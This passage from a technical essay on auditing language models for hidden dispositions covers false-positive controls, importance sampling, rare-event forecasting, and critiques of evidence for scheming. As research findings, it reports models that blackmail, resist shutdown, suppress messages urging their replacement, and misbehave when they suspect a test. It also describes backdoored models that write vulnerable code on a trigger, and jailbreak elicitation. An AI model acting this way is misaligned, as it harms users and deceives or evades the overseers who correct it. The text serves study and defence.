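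A search used to compare two models must not be so strong that both reach the maximum score. With plain Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B scored 51.0% for self-harm encouragement and Llama-3.2-3B scored 83.3%. With WILT, both scored nearly 100%. *BLOOM-WILT* concludes that the two are equally unsafe, but a search that also elicits goblins from both models may have hidden a real difference between them. An auditor could instead raise $\beta$ in small steps and record the value at which each model first shows the behavior.

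Searching for an absurd behavior, as in the goblin test, needs no second model. The auditor lists behaviors that nobody would have trained into the target, such as recommending a hat in every answer to a programming question, and searches for each. If the search elicits six of 20 behaviors, its false-positive rate for behaviors of that kind is around 30%. The absurd behaviors should be about as hard to elicit as the suspected one. Safety training makes it harder to elicit encouragement of self-harm but not talk about goblins, so an absurd control may be too easy. A behavior that is both absurd and mildly harmful would be a fairer comparison.

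Testing on fresh prompts guards against interventions that work by dictating the output. Fort found that when one change to the activations has to force a different random string in each of $n$ contexts, the length it can control falls in proportion:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa}{n}$$

For the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, $\kappa$ is about 128, so with eight contexts the change controls only about 16 tokens in each. Fort did not test more than eight contexts, but if the pattern continued to 1,000, the change would control about an eighth of a token in each. A vector that leads to different vulnerable code to suit each of 1,000 new requests can't be specifying that code, so the model must be writing it. The test doesn't rule out a fixed phrase that appears in every response, and it doesn't distinguish a disposition from an ability, since jailbreaks also work on new requests.

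Removing parts of the input shows which parts matter. Suppose a search on the insecure coder returns a request for a login page with two extra sentences. One mentions that the site goes live on Monday, and the other asks the model to build the database query by joining strings, which is itself an unsafe technique. The auditor deletes the sentences in turn and measures how often the code is vulnerable. The results might look like this:

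| Prompt | Target | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 95% | 90% |
| Without "goes live on Monday" | 92% | 89% |
| Without "join strings" | 85% | 3% |
| Neither sentence | 2% | 2% |

The full prompt looks like a false alarm because it works on both models. Deleting the sentence about Monday seems to confirm this, since it changes almost nothing. Only the third row reveals the backdoor, which the request for unsafe code had masked. Deleting one part at a time can also miss a cue that the prompt contains twice, so auditors should test combinations of deletions when practical. Shortening the prompt also limits how much of the behavior the search could have created.

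These controls would still let through some unwanted finds, including many natural triggers in clean models and many of the strings that worked in the trojan competitions without matching a planted trigger. Such finds reflect real properties of the model, though perhaps not the ones the auditor was looking for.

### What a flag is worth when the disposition is rare

Even a tool that usually detects the disposition can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose 2% of models have a certain hidden disposition, and the tool flags 90% of those and 30% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have the disposition and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 2,940 of the 9,800 clean models. The probability that a flagged model has the disposition is

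$$P(\text{disposition} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.3} = \frac{180}{3{,}120} \approx 5.8\%$$

A flag therefore raises the probability from 2% to about 6%, so roughly 16 of every 17 flagged models are clean. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only 20 of the 6,880 unflagged models, or about 0.3%, have the disposition. The assumed false-positive rate of 30% is not pessimistic, since Wang and Mannby's yes-or-no question had a much higher rate on their clean model.

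A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If a reference-model comparison confirms 80% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones, 144 real cases and 294 false ones remain, and the probability that a remaining case is real rises to 33%. Another independent test of the same quality would raise it to about 80%. But the mistakes may not be independent. A model that is easy to steer could fail searches for self-harm encouragement and deception for the same reason, and the second failure would then add little evidence.

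Testing for more behaviors makes false positives more likely. If the tool tests for ten independent behaviors, each with a 5% false-positive rate, it would flag 40% of clean models for at least one of them.

Flags in this example are right more often than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below about 1.8%. To establish that with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to run the tool on about 160 clean models without a false alarm, but the test of Microsoft's scanner included 13.

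## What elicited behavior says about propensity

Suppose the controls hold up, and a search has found a prompt that leads the insecure coder, and no reference model, to write a vulnerable query. To decide whether to release the model, its developer also needs to know the model's propensity to do this over a stated range of situations. If $D(x)$ is the probability that the prompt $x$ comes up in those situations, and $p(B \mid x)$ is the probability that the model's reply to it shows the behavior $B$, the propensity is

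$$P_D(B) = \sum_x D(x)\,p(B \mid x)$$

Finding an example of a behavior proves only that the model's total probability of producing it is above zero. That is true of nearly any behavior, because a model that samples its tokens gives almost every possible reply some probability.

Suppose the prompt succeeds 60% of the time but comes up once in a billion queries. It adds $6 \times 10^{-10}$ to the sum, so a service with two billion queries a day would see 1.2 failures a day from it. Now suppose that plain requests for a login page make up 1% of the traffic and go wrong once in 100,000 replies. These requests would cause 200 failures a day, about 170 times as many as the first prompt. But an auditor who tried such a request a thousand times would probably see no failures, and would report only the first prompt.

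Variants of the exotic prompt may also cause failures. If ten million of them each come up as often as the original and work as well, together they cause failures in 0.6% of all queries. The auditor can't tell from one example how many variants there are.

### Turning a search into an estimate

A search deliberately visits unusual inputs, so the share of its attempts that succeed says nothing about ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let $p(z)$ be the ordinary probability of a case $z$, which can be a prompt, a reply or both, and let $q(z)$ be the probability that the search produces it. Then

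$$P(B) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,\mathbf{1}[z \in B]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z \in B]$ is 1 if the case shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The propensity bound uses the same ratio but averages its logarithm, which gives a lower bound instead of an estimate.

Suppose one ordinary request in a million mentions a live product. The auditor writes 1,000 otherwise typical requests, half of which mention one. Each of those 500 has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. If 300 of them lead to vulnerable code, the estimated failure rate for ordinary requests is $300 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 1{,}000 = 6 \times 10^{-7}$. With random requests, the auditor would need about 1.7 million to expect a single failure.

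The other 500 requests count for about 2 each. Suppose the model also fails on one in 100,000 of them for an unrelated reason. The auditor will almost certainly see no such failure, and the estimate will then be nearly 18 times too low. If one does appear, it alone adds 0.002 to the estimate, making it almost 200 times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions, but an auditor usually runs the procedure once. In practice, the estimate covers only the kinds of failure that the search has found.

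Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on events whose true probabilities they could measure. They fed three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. They then estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs, too few to estimate these rates by random sampling.

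One of Wu and Hilton's methods adapts GCG to move among inputs partly at random, rather than adopting the best swap it has tried. It favors inputs that are likely under the distribution and raise the target token's logit. Wu and Hilton point out that any method for finding failures can become an estimator in this way if the importance weights can be computed. For an investigator model, the weights require two probabilities: that the investigator writes a given prompt, which the auditor can read off, and that a user would write it, which is hard to determine.

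### Estimating without a single example

Importance sampling needs at least one input that produces the behavior, so it fails on triggers like the factors of RSA-2048. Wu and Hilton's second approach needs none. *Quadratic logit decomposition* runs the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the model computes its logits. It splits each activation vector into a part $a$ along a direction that favors the target token and a remainder $b$, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$:

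$$P(B) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \in S\big\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of activations for which the target token wins.

Suppose the token wins only when both parts, $a$ and $b$, are extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about seven have an extreme $a$ and about seven an extreme $b$, but probably none has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion combinations, and both parts are extreme in roughly 43 of them, which is the correct rate of about one in 100 million. This calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be even if they are uncorrelated.

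Wu and Hilton argue that an output's probability can be estimated without finding an input that produces it. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but we can estimate how often that hash would appear by treating the hashes as random. Their own estimation method would still miss an internal switch that never changes on ordinary inputs, because recombining samples can't produce a value that none of them contains.

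In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling and the activation-based method both beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor would not have those probabilities. When they repeated the test without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the activation-based method tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens.

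Which of these errors is worse depends on how one scores them. Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, one ten times too low gets 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more it penalizes underestimates. They also introduced an estimator that moves through the activations in stages toward the rare event. When the score penalized both errors about equally, the new estimator beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer guarding against a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older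 method for that reason. The evidence for both methods so far comes from models with at most four layers and from single-token events.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Other work applies importance sampling to whole replies from models that people use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing that one reply per prompt can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small chat models 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

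To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues steer the model away from refusing, sample from the steered version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the unmodified model is to write it. This weighting addresses the usual objection that steering produces unnatural activations, because each reply counts only as much as its probability under the unmodified model allows. They also mix in some of the original distribution so that no reply becomes impossible. LogitTilt's replies would be harder to reweight because its probability floor rules some replies out.

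The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions. But direct sampling with 10,000 replies can check rates only down to about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, and nobody has checked those.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model replies harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ of replying harmfully. The highest estimate among the paraphrases was 28%. An accurate rate for one prompt is therefore little guide to the rate for other wordings of the same question.

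### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer can test thousands of prompts but not billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of a much larger number will be. They measure each test query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that a reply to it shows the behavior, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

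Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores

$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to shares too small to observe.

Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1% of at least $10^{-4}$. A line through these two points implies that each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5. The worst of 10,000 queries should then elicit the behavior about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%, although no test query came close to that last rate.

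Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The method also did well in a smaller test that used sampled replies.

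They then forecast misaligned choices, which matter more to an alignment auditor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The researchers say that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model would do in an open-ended task.

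The method assumes that the worst queries in deployment come from the same population as the worst queries in the test, only further into the extreme. That is plausible for jailbreaks of gradually increasing strength, but not for a backdoor. If none of the 1,000 test requests mentions a live product, their scores contain no information about what the insecure coder does when a request mentions one, and the forecast will look reassuring. An auditor has to search for the requests that trigger the backdoor before forecasting anything about them.

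### Whose prompts?

All of these numbers depend on the chosen distribution of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's replies. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens using the embeddings of a second, surrogate model. It then estimates how often such strings lead to a runaway reply, such as one of at least 20,000 tokens.

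RARETRAP reaches rare events in stages. For Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of replies to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 440 tokens. The method made small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, keeping only changes that still gave replies of at least 440 tokens, until it had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 645 tokens. In a third set, built the same way from those, 33.1% of the replies reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of the three shares:

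$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.331 = 0.0033$$

This took 2,800 replies. Directly sampling the same number would have found about nine runaway replies, so the reduction in sampling is modest here, but it grows as the event becomes rarer.

Changing the surrogate changes which strings are common, and it shifted the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of the strings built from its own embeddings, but on only 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's. The same switch raised Mistral-7B's rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. Their estimates agreed well with direct sampling in the four configurations they checked, but they do not claim accuracy for rarer events.

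Past conversations with users are a more natural source of prompts. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI already estimates how often undesired behaviors occur in deployment-like conversations, but that these direct estimates become imprecise when the behavior is rare. Past conversations can also go out of date. A backdoor triggered by the year 2028 almost never activates in earlier traffic, but every copy of the model could start misbehaving at once when that year arrives. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and they expect attackers to adapt their queries to the model.

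### Is a contrived failure evidence?

Some researchers would act on a failure they discovered even if its estimated rate were tiny. Wu and Hilton argue that some behaviors would be so catastrophic that they must not happen even once in deployment, where a model may receive far more inputs than in training. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about outputs so unlikely that developers would almost never see them in testing.

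A stronger argument is that a model may look for the right conditions itself. Wu and Hilton describe a model that searches for clues about whether it is in training or deployment, and behaves well only in training. An AI agent that reads files and browses the web chooses much of its own input, so $D$ depends partly on what the model does. If the insecure coder could check whether a product was live, it would no longer matter how rarely users mention that it is.

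In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are skeptical of much of the evidence that models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare it with research in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes could learn language. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not measure how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analyzed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

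Summerfield and colleagues see the same risk in scenarios that researchers adjust until a model misbehaves. In one well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee, but the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal. They also discuss models that resist being shut down after being told to finish a task no matter what. These instructions conflict, and the model might waver just as much if it had conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it did, the shutdown result would be evidence of confusion rather than of a particular concern for survival. This criticism applies more strongly to an optimizer, which can make thousands of adjustments where a researcher makes a few dozen.

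They also compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a goal from a performance, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a model that plays a saboteur while connected to a company's real database can damage it. The developer needs to know whether ordinary work ever puts the model in that role.

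Summerfield and colleagues reject the claim that single examples are enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They argue that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can only tell which if it happens repeatedly. This is right about motives but less convincing about precautions, because a developer may sensibly add a safeguard after one serious failure without knowing what caused it.

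### Misbehaving for the researchers

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that a model that appears to be scheming may instead have recognized a safety test and misbehaved because that is the interesting result the researchers seem to want. They asked several models whether they were being evaluated or talking to a real user. Even when the system prompt stated that the model was deployed, the models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that if models misbehave even though they suspect a test, they can't simply be hiding bad intentions from their evaluators.

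The evidence is suggestive at best. A model that answers "evaluation" when asked may not have considered the question unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues had already raised this objection to similar research. The models also said "real user" in 45% to 85% of cases, and the misbehavior might come from those cases. Baek and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might notice signs of a test but misbehave anyway if it considered them unreliable. They also looked inside one model for signs of sycophancy or scheming. Features related to ratings differed most between monitored and unmonitored conversations, but Baek and colleagues concluded that current methods can't distinguish the two motives.

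A model that misbehaves to please researchers should behave better once it stops suspecting a test, whereas a model that hides bad intentions should behave worse. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehavior became slightly more common, which is some evidence that this model doesn't misbehave only to please researchers.

### Measuring what changes the behavior

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK AI Security Institute, as Summerfield and colleagues do, tried to meet these criticisms with a large controlled experiment. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six of the factors were strategic, which means they should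 matter to a model pursuing a goal. These included a conflict between the model's goal and its users' goals, a threat to replace the model, and whether the action would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions to act independently.

In the first versions of the scenarios, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers had to adjust the scenarios until some misbehavior appeared. The absolute rates therefore mean little, and the researchers measured relative changes instead:

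$$\frac{P(\text{misbehavior})}{1 - P(\text{misbehavior})} = \exp\big(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})\big)$$

Here $F_i$ is the setting of factor $i$, $c_i$ is its effect, and $b$ sets the baseline for each model and scenario. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

Relative changes can mislead too. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehavior will probably become rarer whatever they remove, because they selected a version that happened to produce it. They might wrongly conclude that the model was protecting itself. To avoid this *circular analysis*, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. An auditor who deletes parts of an optimized prompt has the same problem, and could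 reduce it by searching for additions that work on average across versions with and without the suspected cue.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors explained. Their share was between 30% and 70% for most models and showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with its users' goals, increased misbehavior in 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect. Such consistency is hard to explain as a quirk of one scenario. Whether the action would achieve its purpose had little effect, which is some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions for their consequences. However, the models may have missed the cues about this, which were often subtler than those about threats and conflicts.

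A large effect can have a benign cause. In one scenario, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but failed to send the email much more often when there was one. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first, which is a reasonable response to a tense situation. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that results from scenarios adjusted to produce misbehavior may not carry over to natural ones, and that some models noticed they were being tested.

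### Possible, likely or purposeful

An audit report can draw three different conclusions from an elicited behavior, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | A reply that the unmodified model gives again on new samples, and a reference model that doesn't give it under the same search |
| The model is likely to do this in use | A rate with an error range, measured or estimated over prompts that resemble real use |
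| The behavior serves a goal | Controlled changes showing that the behavior depends on whether it would achieve the goal, and that the model switches to other means when the first is blocked |

Optimization is well suited to the first. For the second, it can supply the rare cases that importance sampling needs, but the auditor must get their probabilities another way. The third requires experiments designed around a particular goal. If the insecure coder had the goal of giving attackers access, it should stop inserting vulnerabilities that a reviewer is certain to catch, and it might leak a password instead when it isn't writing database code. Wang and Mannby's backdoored model kept inserting vulnerabilities even when the prompt promised human review. That looks more like an automatic response than a plan, although the model may have ignored the promise or treated it as false.

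A behavior can be likely without serving any goal, and a vulnerable query that leaks customer data does the same harm either way. Knowing the goal mainly helps predict what the model will do in situations that nobody has tested. A reflex should appear where its trigger appears, so removing the trigger from the input may be enough to prevent it, whereas a model with a goal might find another way to pursue it.
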